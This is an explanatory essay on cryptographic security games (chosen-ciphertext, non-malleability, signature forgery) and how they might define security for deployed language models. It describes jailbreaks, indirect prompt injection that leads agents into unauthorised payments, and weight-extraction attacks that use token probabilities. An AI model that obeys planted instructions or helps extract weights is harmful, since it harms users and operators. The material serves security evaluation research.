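# Chosen-ciphertext games as a model for attackers who query language models

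## The chosen-ciphertext game

In a chosen-ciphertext attack on an encryption scheme, the attacker makes up ciphertexts, gets someone who holds the key to decrypt them, and uses the answers to read a message meant for somebody else. Cryptographers study such attacks as a game between two players. The *adversary*, an algorithm or a person, tries to break the scheme. The *challenger* runs the scheme honestly, holds its secrets and referees. A scheme counts as secure if no efficient adversary can win noticeably more often than by guessing. The approach goes back to the early 1980s, and standards bodies still use it to set requirements for new encryption schemes.

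People who probe a deployed language model also choose their inputs and read the outputs, so the same kind of game might work as a definition of security for language models. That depends on details of the original game that are easy to overlook.

### What encryption should hide

A public-key encryption scheme consists of three algorithms. *Key generation* takes a security parameter k, which sets the length of the keys, and outputs a matching public key and secret key. It must use randomness, because otherwise anyone could rerun it and get the same keys. *Encryption* takes the public key and a message (the plaintext) and outputs a ciphertext. *Decryption* takes the secret key and a ciphertext and outputs either a message or a symbol meaning "invalid". *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) also requires that decrypting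 an honestly made ciphertext always returns the original message, and that encryption and decryption run in polynomial time, meaning that a fixed polynomial in the input length bounds the number of steps.

Requiring only that nobody can recover the message without the secret key is much too weak a definition of security for such a scheme. *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) gives the example of a client who sends a stockbroker one of three orders: buy IBM, sell IBM or hold IBM. The original form of RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can therefore learn the order without decrypting anything, by encrypting all three orders with the broker's public key and seeing which result matches the ciphertext the client sent.

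*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) requires that even an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the ciphertext cannot obtain any information about the plaintext. The indistinguishability game makes "any information" precise enough to use in proofs.

### The game, move by move

1. The challenger runs key generation, gives the adversary the public key and keeps the secret key.
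2. The adversary picks two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁, and hands both to the challenger.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to get a hidden bit b, encrypts m_b, and gives the adversary the resulting ciphertext. This ciphertext is the *challenge*.
4. The adversary outputs a guess b′.

The adversary wins if b′ = b. That equation is the *winning condition*, the event that counts as a break.

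The definition is strong because the adversary chooses the messages. If it cannot tell apart encryptions of the two messages that suit it best, it cannot tell apart encryptions of "buy" and "sell" either. The messages must have the same length because encryption is not meant to hide length. Otherwise, an adversary could submit a word and a novel and win by looking at the size of the challenge. The game also rules out every deterministic encryption scheme, because the adversary can encrypt m₀ itself and compare the result with the challenge. Any scheme that passes must therefore mix fresh randomness into each ciphertext.

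Goldwasser and Micali also gave a more direct definition, *semantic security*, which requires that anything one can compute about the plaintext with the ciphertext could also be computed without it. They showed that a scheme that passes the two-message game is also semantically secure, and others later proved the converse. Cryptographers mostly use the game because it makes proofs easier.

Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, a tutorial on electronic voting, warn newcomers that a security game is a probability experiment and not a procedure to execute. They suggest reading a game by finding the secret, then what the adversary sees, then the line that defines a win. The same approach helps with variants. NIST's *Recommendations for KEMs* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute, covers key encapsulation, in which the ciphertext delivers a fresh random key. The hidden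 bit and the guess stay the same in that game, but the adversary submits no messages. It receives a ciphertext along with either the true key or an unrelated random string, and has to say which.

### Advantage and negligible probability

An adversary that ignores the challenge and flips a coin wins half the time, so a raw winning rate of 50% means nothing. Cryptographers rescale the rate and call the result the *advantage*:

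advantage = |2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1|

The probability is taken over all the randomness in the game, which comes from the keys, the hidden bit, the encryption and any coins the adversary flips. An adversary that guesses by flipping a coin has advantage 0, one that is right three times in four has advantage 0.5, and one that is always right has advantage 1. Because of the absolute value, an adversary that is always wrong also has advantage 1, since it could reverse its answers and always be right.

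It is often easier to think of the advantage as the gap between how often the adversary answers "1" when the hidden bit is 1 and how often it does so when the bit is 0. If those rates are 60% and 40%, the advantage is 0.2.

Conventions vary a little. Bellare and colleagues leave out the absolute value. Naor and Yung, in *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*, bound |Pr[success] − Pr[failure]|, which is the same quantity because the two probabilities sum to 1. NIST, and Keeler and Smyth, compare the winning probability directly with 1/2, without doubling, so an adversary that is right three times in four scores 0.25 on their scale and 0.5 on the other. This difference doesn't affect whether a scheme is secure, but it matters when comparing published figures.

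The advantage is usually required to be *negligible*. A function ε(k) of the security parameter is negligible if for every constant c ≥ 0 there is a k_c such that ε(k) ≤ k^(−c) for all k ≥ k_c. In other words, it eventually drops below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k¹⁰⁰ and every other inverse power of k, and stays there. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible (it is below 1/k¹⁰ from k = 59 onwards), but 1/k¹⁰ is not, since it is larger than 1/k¹¹ for all k > 1. Cryptographers use this threshold because an efficient adversary can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, and a polynomial times a negligible function is still negligible.

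A scheme is then secure if every polynomial-time adversary has negligible advantage. This definition only describes what happens as keys grow, so a scheme could meet it even if anyone could break it at every key length in actual use. People who choose key lengths therefore want concrete figures as well. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, the rules for its search for encryption that would resist quantum computers, sets five strength categories. Even in the lowest, breaking a scheme must require at least about as much computation as searching for a 128-bit key.

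### Letting the adversary ask questions

In the game so far, the adversary works alone with the public key. Real attackers can often also send arbitrary strings to a server, which will try to decrypt them, and learn from whatever they can observe of its reaction. For example, in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the web security protocol SSL using only its error messages.

The game gives the adversary an *oracle*, an interface that answers queries without showing how it computed the answers. A decryption oracle takes any ciphertext and returns the result of decrypting it with the secret key. The adversary may make *adaptive queries*, choosing each one after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. Three standard attacks differ in when the adversary can use the oracle.

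| Attack | Decryption oracle before the challenge | Decryption oracle after the challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPA (chosen-plaintext) | no | no |
| CCA1 (chosen-ciphertext, "lunchtime") | yes | no |
| CCA2 (adaptive chosen-ciphertext) | yes | yes, for anything except the challenge |

A chosen-plaintext attacker can get encryptions of messages of its choice. With a public key it can make those itself, so CPA needs no oracle and the four moves above already describe it. (In symmetric encryption, where the same secret key encrypts and decrypts, the challenger has to supply an encryption oracle.)

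Naor and Yung formalised CCA1, nicknamed the "lunchtime attack" after a story about someone who uses the decryption machine while everybody else is at lunch, hoping to learn something that will help with later messages. They also built the first public-key scheme proven secure against this attack. It encrypts each message separately under two keys and attaches a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. The receiver checks the proof before decrypting.

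Rackoff and Simon (1992), in *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, thought that the timing in the lunchtime attack was artificial. Attackers learn about ciphertexts from the key holder's seemingly honest behavior, which can occur after the target message is sent as well as before. Rackoff and Simon therefore let the adversary keep making decryption queries after receiving the challenge. Without any restriction, the adversary could submit the challenge itself for decryption, which they call a playback attack, and no scheme could pass. The challenger therefore refuses that single query. Such a rule is an *exclusion rule*, which removes wins that would not show a weakness in the scheme. For encryption, the rule can be written in one line, though people disagree about where it belongs in the definition.

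### Non-malleability

People expect more from encryption than secrecy. Dwork and Naor, in *Non-Malleability*, describe a protocol for flipping a coin. Alice and then Bob each encrypt a random bit under a judge's public key and send it to the judge. The judge decrypts and announces both bits, and the result is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Bob cannot read Alice's bit, but if he can turn her ciphertext into a different ciphertext of the same bit, he can make the result always 0 without knowing which bit he sent. If he can produce a ciphertext of the opposite bit, he can make the result always 1. He can do either with Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, even though it is semantically secure.

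Dolev, Dwork and Naor defined the missing property, non-malleability, in *Non-Malleable Cryptography*. A scheme is *non-malleable* if someone who holds a ciphertext cannot produce a different ciphertext with a related plaintext. Bellare and colleagues later expressed this as a game much like the one above. The adversary names a distribution of messages. The challenger draws a message x from it and gives the adversary an encryption of x. The adversary then outputs a relation R and one or more new ciphertexts, and succeeds if R holds between x and their decryptions. A ciphertext does not count if it copies the challenge or decrypts to "invalid".

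The baseline needs more care here than in the guessing game because some relations hold by chance. For example, "the two messages are different" is nearly always true, so an adversary that names this relation has achieved nothing. Bellare and colleagues therefore draw a second message, which the adversary has no information about, from the same distribution and check how often R holds for that message instead. The advantage is the difference between the two success rates. An advantage always measures how much better the adversary does than a stated baseline, which in the guessing game is a coin flip.

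### Six notions and how they relate

Following a suggestion by Moni Naor, Bellare and colleagues combined each of the two goals, indistinguishability (IND) and non-malleability (NM), with each of the three attacks to get six notions of security: IND-CPA, IND-CCA1, IND-CCA2, NM-CPA, NM-CCA1 and NM-CCA2. IND-CPA comes from Goldwasser and Micali, IND-CCA1 from Naor and Yung, IND-CCA2 from Rackoff and Simon, and the three NM notions from Dolev, Dwork and Naor. For every pair of notions, Bellare and colleagues either proved that one implies the other or built a scheme that meets one and fails the other.

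One of these counterexamples modifies any IND-CCA1 scheme to encrypt both the message and a copy with every bit flipped, and to send the two ciphertexts side by side. Decryption uses only the first half. The new scheme is still IND-CCA1, but swapping the halves produces a valid encryption of the flipped message. For random k-bit messages this attack has advantage 1 − 2^(−k), and it needs no decryption oracle. So a scheme can keep its messages secret from a lunchtime attacker and still fail non-malleability under a chosen-plaintext attack, the weakest kind. NM-CPA does not imply IND-CCA1 either.

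Under CCA2, indistinguishability and non-malleability become equivalent. To show that the first implies the second, suppose that an adversary B does well at the NM-CCA2 game. We can use B to build an adversary A for the IND-CCA2 game. A draws two messages x₀ and x₁ from B's distribution and submits them. It passes the challenge to B, which returns a relation R and some new ciphertexts. A sends those to the decryption oracle, which has to answer because none of them is the challenge. If R holds between x₀ and the decryptions, A guesses 0. Otherwise it flips a coin. A's advantage is half of B's, so if every IND-CCA2 adversary has negligible advantage, every NM-CCA2 adversary does too. Informally, an adversary that can have its own ciphertexts decrypted gains nothing more from being able to produce ciphertexts related to the challenge.

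IND-CCA2 therefore implies NM-CCA2. It also implies the weaker notions of both indistinguishability and non-malleability, since an adversary with full access to the oracle can do anything that one with less access can. So a designer who proves IND-CCA2 has also proved the other five notions. Bellare and colleagues took this as support for the view that adaptive attacks are the right ones to focus on, and proposed that "CCA" without a number should mean CCA2. NIST now uses the term that way.

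IND-CCA2 also became the standard target because it makes encryption safe to build with. Protocol designers like to think of a ciphertext as a sealed envelope, and Shoup shows what they need for that to be reasonable. Suppose you leave a secret in escrow. You encrypt it, together with a description of who may have it, under the public key of a trusted third party, and publish the ciphertext. The third party decrypts what people bring in, but releases the contents only to someone with the matching credentials. A cheat who brings your ciphertext therefore gets nothing without the right credentials, and IND-CCA2 guarantees that decrypting any other ciphertext reveals nothing about your secret. The exclusion rule draws the same line between your ciphertext and all others, which makes it look much less arbitrary. Bellare and colleagues concede that the attack seems artificial if taken too literally,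 but argue that key-exchange protocols create this very situation and that general-purpose tools ought to withstand it.

In its search for post-quantum standards, NIST made IND-CCA2 the security goal for general use and accepted IND-CPA only for schemes that use each key once. When estimating a scheme's strength, evaluators could assume an attacker who obtains up to 2⁶⁴ decryptions. This limit is a *query budget*, the number of queries the adversary may make. Cryptographers believe ML-KEM, the first scheme standardized through that search, meets IND-CCA2.

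### A scheme that fails: ElGamal with small numbers

ElGamal encryption is secure in the CPA game under a standard assumption, but an attacker can win the CCA2 game with a single query. The scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, where p = 2q + 1 and q is also prime. In this example, p = 23, q = 11 and the generator is 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6 and 12, and then they repeat. Messages are numbers from this list.

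The secret key is 6, and the public key is 18, the remainder left by 2⁶ = 64. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r and computes u = 2^r and e = 18^r · m. The ciphertext is the pair (u, e). To decrypt, the receiver divides e by u⁶. This works because u⁶ and 18^r both equal 2^(6r).

In the game, the adversary submits m₀ = 9 and m₁ = 4. If the hidden bit is 0 and the challenger picks r = 3, then u = 2³ = 8. 18³ leaves remainder 13, and 13 · 9 = 117 leaves remainder 2, so the challenge is (8, 2).

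The adversary doubles the second number and asks for the decryption of (8, 4). This ciphertext differs from the challenge, so the challenger has to answer. It computes 8⁶, which leaves remainder 13, and divides 4 by 13. The result is 18, since 13 · 18 = 234 leaves remainder 4. The adversary halves 18, gets m₀ = 9 and guesses 0. If the hidden bit had been 1, the answer would have been 8, and halving it would have given 4. The adversary is never wrong, so its advantage is 1, even though it never learns the secret key or the random number r.

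Shoup points out that if (u, e) is an ElGamal encryption of m, then (u, e · a) encrypts a · m. ElGamal is therefore malleable, and a malleable scheme is insecure under CCA2 because the adversary can request the decryption of an altered ciphertext and undo the alteration to recover the original message.

The numbers used in practice are vastly larger. With p = 23, anyone can find the secret key by trying at most eleven exponents. Shoup describes RSA numbers of around 300 decimal digits, and the best algorithms he knew of for recovering an ElGamal key were about as slow as those for breaking RSA by factoring. But larger numbers don't prevent the doubling trick, which takes one multiplication and one query at any length. The trick fails for a CCA1 adversary, which loses access to the oracle before (8, 2) arrives.

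The fix is to have the receiver reject altered ciphertexts. Dolev, Dwork and Naor had a provably secure scheme in 1991, but by Shoup's estimate it would have needed gigabytes to encrypt one short message. The Cramer–Shoup scheme, the first practical one with a proof, adds two numbers to an ElGamal ciphertext, one of which is a check value that depends on a hash of the rest. Doubling e changes the hash, so the check fails and the receiver rejects the ciphertext. The scheme takes about twice as much computation as plain ElGamal.

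Malleability can also be useful. Some voting systems multiply encrypted votes together and decrypt only the total, which works because the encryption is malleable. For ballots, Keeler and Smyth typically ask for a security notion between IND-CPA and IND-CCA2, in which the adversary gets a single batch of decryptions after the challenge. They chose it because a tally decrypts all the ballots in one batch. A game for a different kind of system also needs an oracle that matches what that system does.

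A *deployed model* is a language model that outsiders can use, together with any filters and instructions its operator has added. Its *context* is all the text it reads before answering, including the operator's hidden system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved documents. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets the model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is *indirect* when the attacker plants the text in material that the model reads for someone else. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or code. An attacker who tries a jailbreak, reads the refusal and rewords the request is making adaptive queries in the ordinary sense. To model this as a game, we have to define which inputs the oracle accepts, how much of the system's behaviour it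 returns, and what counts as a win. In the encryption game, the oracle decrypts ciphertexts and the attacker wins by guessing one bit correctly.

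## Choosing the winning condition

The encryption game ends with a guess because encryption exists to keep secrets. People attack deployed models for more varied reasons, and a game is informative only if winning it means achieving the attacker's goal. Most attacks have one of four goals.

| Goal | What counts as a win | Closest cryptographic game | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn a hidden fact | naming the right one of two possibilities | indistinguishability | 1/2 |
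| Rebuild the weights | parameters that behave like the real ones | key recovery | practically 0 |
| Obtain a forbidden output | text that the policy rules out | forgery | how often the system fails anyway |
| Trigger an unauthorised action | a tool call that nobody with authority wanted | forgery | how often the system fails anyway |

A system can be safe in one of these games and wide open in another.

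### Guessing a fact and producing a text

The indistinguishability game carries over almost unchanged when the attacker wants to learn a secret that an operator hid in the model's context, such as which of two instructions is in the system prompt, or whether the developer trained on a particular medical record. The challenger uses the hidden bit to choose between the two possible setups.

It is tempting to use this game for text that the model must never reproduce, too. If nobody can even tell whether a passage was in the training data, surely nobody can extract it. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, show that this doesn't follow. They start from differential privacy, a guarantee that one training record changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small error term. The guarantee limits how much a model can help someone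 reconstruct a record:

Pr[reconstruction] ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/π)

Here π is the chance of producing the text without the model, and the formula leaves out the error term. With ε = 1, an account number that someone could guess once in a million tries without the model has a chance below three in a million with it. But a passage from a famous book, which people could already continue correctly half the time, may come out up to 73% of the time. The guarantee limits how much the model raises the chance of producing the text, but the book's publisher cares about the total chance.

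A string's probability can also reveal that it was in the training data even when the model would almost never output it. For example, training might raise the probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million, a 10,000-fold increase. Liu and colleagues found fragments of both kinds when they scored Enron emails with a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model. To protect text from extraction, they propose a definition that uses no baseline. A system is (l, b)-inextractable if every adversary needs at least 2^b queries on average to extract any protected run of l tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). With b = 20, that is about a million queries.

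### Jailbreaks as forgeries

Cryptographers also have a game for attackers who want to produce something. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) used it to define what it means to forge a digital signature. A signer computes signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key.

1. The challenger generates both keys, publishes the public one and keeps the secret one.
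2. The adversary submits messages of its choice, adaptively, and the challenger signs each one.
3. The adversary outputs a message and a signature.

In a *forgery game*, the adversary wins by producing a valid signature on a message the challenger never signed. The game has no hidden bit, and a random string is almost never a valid signature, so the advantage is the probability of winning. Goldwasser and colleagues justify giving the adversary a signing oracle by noting that a notary public has to sign more or less any document people bring in. They exclude messages the challenger has already signed because passing around an authentic handwritten signature isn't forgery.

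"A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks" ranks four ways of breaking a signature scheme. In a *total break*, the adversary computes the secret key. In *universal forgery*, it finds an efficient way to sign any message. In *selective forgery*, it signs one message that it fixed in advance, and in *existential forgery*, it signs at least one message, which may be nonsense. Each has a counterpart for language models. Recovering the weights is a total break, and a jailbreak that works for every request is a universal forgery. Getting an answer to one particular dangerous question is a selective forgery, and getting the model to break any of its rules is an existential forgery.

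Cryptographers prefer to prove that existential forgery is infeasible, because that rules out the other three. For language models, this standard is probably too strict. Policies cover so much that an attacker can usually find some violation, but it may be useless to them, such as a mild insult. Jailbreak researchers therefore tend to choose the harmful request in advance. The survey *SoK* (2026) defines success by having a judge compare the model's response to the original harmful request, rather than to the disguised prompt the attacker sent.

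A jailbreak fits the forgery game better than it fits IND-CCA2. In IND-CCA2, decryption queries only prepare the adversary for its guess about a separate challenge. A jailbreak has no such challenge, and the adversary wins as soon as the deployed model gives a forbidden answer to any of its queries.

The parallel with signature forgery isn't exact, though. A signature obtained from the signer doesn't count as a forgery. Applied literally to jailbreaks, that rule would disqualify all of them, because the forbidden text always comes from the model. The signer in the game signs whatever it receives, so getting a signature from it doesn't show that the attacker has broken the scheme, whereas a model should refuse some requests. In this respect, the model is more like the verifier, which checks signatures. A forger who keeps presenting cheques to a bank wins when the bank accepts one, and a jailbreaker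 who keeps submitting prompts wins when one gets past the model's training and the operator's filters.

Unauthorised actions work the same way. An attacker who plants instructions in an email wins when the agent that reads it makes a payment its user never wanted. Here the forged object is a tool call. A log will record the payment, but it can be much harder to determine whether the user authorised it.

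### Recovering the weights

Key recovery needs its own game because an adversary can achieve it without receiving an answer that looks wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues give Rabin's signature scheme as an example. The signer knows two primes and publishes their product n. To sign a message, which is a number, the signer finds a square root of it modulo n. Forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring n if the adversary sees only signatures on messages it did not choose.

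Now suppose the adversary can choose what gets signed, and n = 77. It picks 10, squares it to get 100, which leaves remainder 23 modulo 77, and asks for a signature on 23. That number has four square roots modulo 77: 10, 67, 32 and 45. The signer can't tell which one the adversary started from, so about half the time it returns 32 or 45. Suppose it returns 45. Then 10 + 45 = 55 shares the factor 11 with 77, which gives the adversary the secret key after one ordinary signature request.

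A language model's weights are its closest equivalent to a secret key. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) were the first to recover some of them precisely from commercial models. They targeted the last layer, which multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Since h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores for all possible prompts lie in a space of only h dimensions. Someone with slightly more than h full lists of scores can find h by counting independent directions, then work out the matrix up to a change of coordinates. No commercial service that they knew of returned full lists, but some let users see the probabilities of the top few tokens and also raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these two features revealed enough information for the attack.

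In early 2024, it cost about $4 in queries to recover the last layer of OpenAI's ada model and about $12 for babbage. The attack also revealed the models' widths (h), 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full last layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The team saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond a single layer.

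Different matrices can produce the same outputs, so a winning condition for this game can't require the exact weights. It has to allow any parameters that reproduce the model's behaviour within a stated error.

Later researchers have determined more of the final layer, but only for small models. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) did this by fitting the high-dimensional ellipse on which a model's scores lie. The model they used had a million parameters and a width of 64. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model of width 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long.

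In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack, with just over a million parameters. At that size the attack took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter, and the copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's even in low-precision arithmetic. But the block was synthetic, and the attacker could send it any vector of real numbers and read the output vector, whereas users of a deployed model send tokens and mostly get text back.

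A proof that nobody can recover the weights would not rule out other ways for an attacker to win. Finlayson and colleagues suggest treating a model's ellipse as its signature, since an output that lies on it almost certainly came from that model. They know of no way to forge such an output without first recovering the ellipse, but they can't rule one out. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) has a stronger result for a signature based on the order in which a model ranks its tokens. Forging that signature is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues made the same distinction in 1988, stressing that they had proved forgery hard, not just key recovery.

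An attacker may not need the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using outputs from its model Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Training on a model's outputs recovers none of its weights, so Claude could be secure in the key-recovery game and Anthropic could still lose much of what the weights are worth. A game for this attacker would have to test how well the model trained on the outputs performs.

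### One game for many attacks

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, try to cover confidentiality, integrity and availability in a single game. They split the context into the user's prompt and the accompanying text, which is everything else. A predicate φ takes the prompt, the accompanying text and the model's result, and returns true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. The adversary tries to make φ return false.

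The adversary always chooses the prompt. A set of flags called ATK fixes what else it may do:

- *see_model*: inspect the model after a given round of training, including the last
- *inject_learn*: replace the training data in a given round
- *inject_infer*: choose the accompanying text
- *black_box*: query the finished model before the final attempt

The game then runs as follows.

1. The challenger trains the model in r rounds, drawing data for each round from a large pool. The adversary inspects the model or swaps the data wherever its flags allow.
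2. When training ends, the adversary sees the final model if *see_model* covers the last round, and queries it if it has *black_box*.
3. The adversary submits a prompt and accompanying text. If it lacks *inject_infer*, the challenger blanks the accompanying text.
4. The challenger runs the model on this input and gets a result.
5. The adversary loses if φ is true. It also loses if a second predicate, ψ, finds from the trace (the record of the whole game) that the win was trivial. Otherwise it wins.

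The trace check deals with adversaries that control the training data. Such an adversary could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can. Villa and colleagues don't write ψ out in full, but they say it should depend on how the adversary changed the data and on the final prompt, accompanying text and result. If the adversary doesn't interfere with training, ψ is always false and excludes nothing.

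Even without an attack, a system sometimes fails. Villa and colleagues call a system *p-complete* if φ holds with probability at least p when no adversary interferes, and they measure the advantage from there:

Adv = Pr[win] − (1 − p)

Suppose p = 0.98 and the system fails 35% of the time under attack. The baseline is 0.02, so the advantage is 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.33. A system is secure at level ε if no efficient adversary with the given flags has an advantage above ε.

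Only the final attempt counts in this game, whereas any query could win the jailbreak game above. Suppose the adversary's best prompt succeeds 2% of the time, independently on each try. Sending it 100 times would win the jailbreak game with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, but the adversary would still win this game only 2% of the time. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker needs just one success, and suggest also counting the average number of prompts needed to get one. At a success rate of 0.35, that average is about three.

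The game also covers less than it is meant to, because φ is evaluated on one result at a time. Recovering the last layer of a model takes millions of queries, each with a harmless answer, so φ never becomes false. Villa and colleagues also leave weight recovery out of the six kinds of attack they compare.

The bit-guessing game was considered for training data and rejected because it would limit how accurate a model could be. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs from n labelled pictures, and the labels are swapped one picture at a time until all n are wrong. If no adversary can detect any single swap with probability above 1/2 + ε, the classifier's behaviour can't change much over the whole series. But a classifier trained on the wrong labels should call cats dogs. The classifier trained on the correct labels is therefore right with probability at most 1/2 + nε, assuming that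 it has no built-in preference for either name. With 1,000 pictures and ε = 0.0001, that limit is 60%.

Villa and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidentiality is incompatible with usefulness, but the conflict only appears when ε is smaller than 1/(2n). At ε = 0.001 the limit is 1.5, which excludes nothing. Their argument shows that a useful classifier can't achieve the *negligible* ε that cryptographers require, but it doesn't rule out weaker protection.

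### What the baseline already includes

The figure of 0.33 depends on what p = 0.98 means. Completeness requires φ to hold with probability at least p for *every* efficient algorithm that writes a prompt and accompanying text without access to the trained model. This is much stricter than a 98% success rate on ordinary requests, because such an algorithm can copy a jailbreak from the internet.

Suppose a published jailbreak makes the system fail 35% of the time. Completeness covers an algorithm that always outputs this jailbreak, so p can be at most 0.65. The baseline is then at least 0.35, and an adversary that uses the same jailbreak has no advantage. An indirect prompt injection whose author never had access to the model also lowers p without raising the advantage, because the algorithm chooses the accompanying text as well.

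If the model is already in use, no adversary can have an advantage above zero. The model's weights no longer change, so among all inputs up to a given length, one has the highest failure rate, and no adversary can do better than submitting it. A program that prints this input needs no access to the model. Completeness covers every efficient algorithm, including this program, even if nobody knows how to write it. The definition is informative only if the challenger trains a fresh model for each game. The advantage then measures how much the adversary gains from studying or tampering with the particular model it faces.

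An operator probably wants known jailbreaks to count against the system. One way to do this is to define p as the success rate on a stated sample of ordinary requests. Then p stays at 0.98 when someone publishes the jailbreak, and the advantage is 0.33, as expected. An evaluator should also publish Pr[win] itself, because a system that fails 35% of the time for everybody gives attackers no advantage.

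### Who decides that the adversary has won

In the signature game, the challenger runs an algorithm that checks the signature. Villa and colleagues say that nobody can implement φ, because correctness and usefulness have no algorithmic definition. A more basic difficulty is that if an algorithm could recognise every unacceptable result with little computation, the operator could use it to filter the model's outputs, and the adversary would never win. So the referee in an interesting game either makes mistakes or has something the deployed system lacks, such as a human expert's time or knowledge of a planted secret.

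In practice, evaluators decide whether an attack succeeded by using human judges, searches for key phrases, or another language model. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) introduces an automated judge that is deliberately conservative, so it misses some real jailbreaks. The paper warns against relying on any such classifier alone, especially to certify a model as safe.

A judge's errors affect the measured advantage. Suppose a judge flags 90% of unacceptable results and 2% of acceptable ones. If the true failure rate is 0.35 under attack and 0.02 at baseline, the measured rates will be 0.9 · 0.35 + 0.02 · 0.65 = 0.328 under attack and about 0.038 at baseline. The measured advantage is then 0.29 instead of 0.33. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this, but only if they are the same under attack as in ordinary use. They may well differ, because an adversary that tries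 thousands of prompts and keeps whatever the judge flags will collect the judge's mistakes along with real violations.

Agents are harder to referee, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. Deleting a file may be routine cleaning or sabotage. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, list what a perfect referee would have to know:

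- what the user's request is meant to achieve
- whether the agent's course of action so far serves that aim
- whether its next action does
- which of the texts that the agent read caused the action
- where each text came from

These five "oracle functions" are ideal specifications, not interfaces that an attacker queries. Real systems can only approximate them, often with a language model as judge.

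Siu and colleagues combine these functions and a record of who may access what into a formula for when an action is secure. They use it to classify attacks, but it would need repairs before it could serve as a winning condition. The formula counts an action as secure only if the user's aim is permitted, so a user who asks for a bioweapon would win even if the agent refused.

Siu and colleagues' formula also fails on one of their own examples, in which a recipe website tells a cooking assistant which payment card to use when ordering ingredients. They call this a violation because only the user may choose the card. But the formula allows instructions from an untrusted source if the resulting action serves the user's task, and they stipulate that this one does. The formula separately requires every action to serve the task, so its clause about sources excludes nothing further.

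In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) take the judge as given and ask the narrower question of whether a given prompt has any response that the judge flags and whose probability is above a certain threshold. They call this the *jailbreak oracle problem*, where the "oracle" is a procedure that would answer the question. A model usually picks each token at random from the most likely candidates, so one prompt can lead to many responses. With ten candidates per token, there are 10²⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens. Any single long response is improbable, so Lin and colleagues set the threshold as a chosen fraction of the average likelihood of the model's responses at that length.

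The program Boa first samples responses at random, then searches the most promising branches. If it finds a forbidden response, it returns that response, and anyone with the same judge can check it. A failed search doesn't show that none exists, because nobody can go through 10²⁰ responses.

Even a correct answer to this question would not give the probability that the adversary wins. Suppose that all responses have the same length and that a model gives the same refusal 90% of the time. The other 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 harmful responses, each with probability 0.0001. The average likelihood of a sampled response is about 0.81, because 90% of samples are the refusal, which has likelihood 0.9. If the threshold is 1% of that average, or 0.0081, no harmful response reaches it, so the answer is no even though the model responds harmfully 10% of the time.

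Suppose a model has a million equally likely responses, one of them harmful. The harmful response is as likely as the average one, so the answer is yes, even though the model produces it only about once in a million tries. To estimate Pr[win], an evaluator has to add up the probabilities of all the forbidden responses, or sample many responses and count the forbidden ones.

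## Specifying what a query returns and how many are allowed

In the CCA2 game, a query returns a message or "invalid", and the adversary can make as many queries as its running time allows. A deployed model is harder to specify because it returns several kinds of information at once and its operator usually limits how much anyone can use it. Both details can determine whether the attacker wins. An attack that fails with only the model's answers might succeed with token probabilities as well, and one that fails after ten queries might succeed after a thousand.

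### What the adversary sees

| Output | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Full text | the answer itself, including any hidden text that the model repeats |
| Accept or refuse | whether the model or a filter blocked the request |
| Token probabilities | how close the model came to answering differently |
| Visible reasoning | which instructions and concerns shaped the answer |
| Tool effects | whether the agent sent an email, changed a file or opened a link |
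| Timing | whether a filter stopped the request before the model ran |

Few attackers see everything a query can return. Someone who plants instructions in a web page usually doesn't read the agent's reply, but may notice that the agent has opened a link or sent a message.

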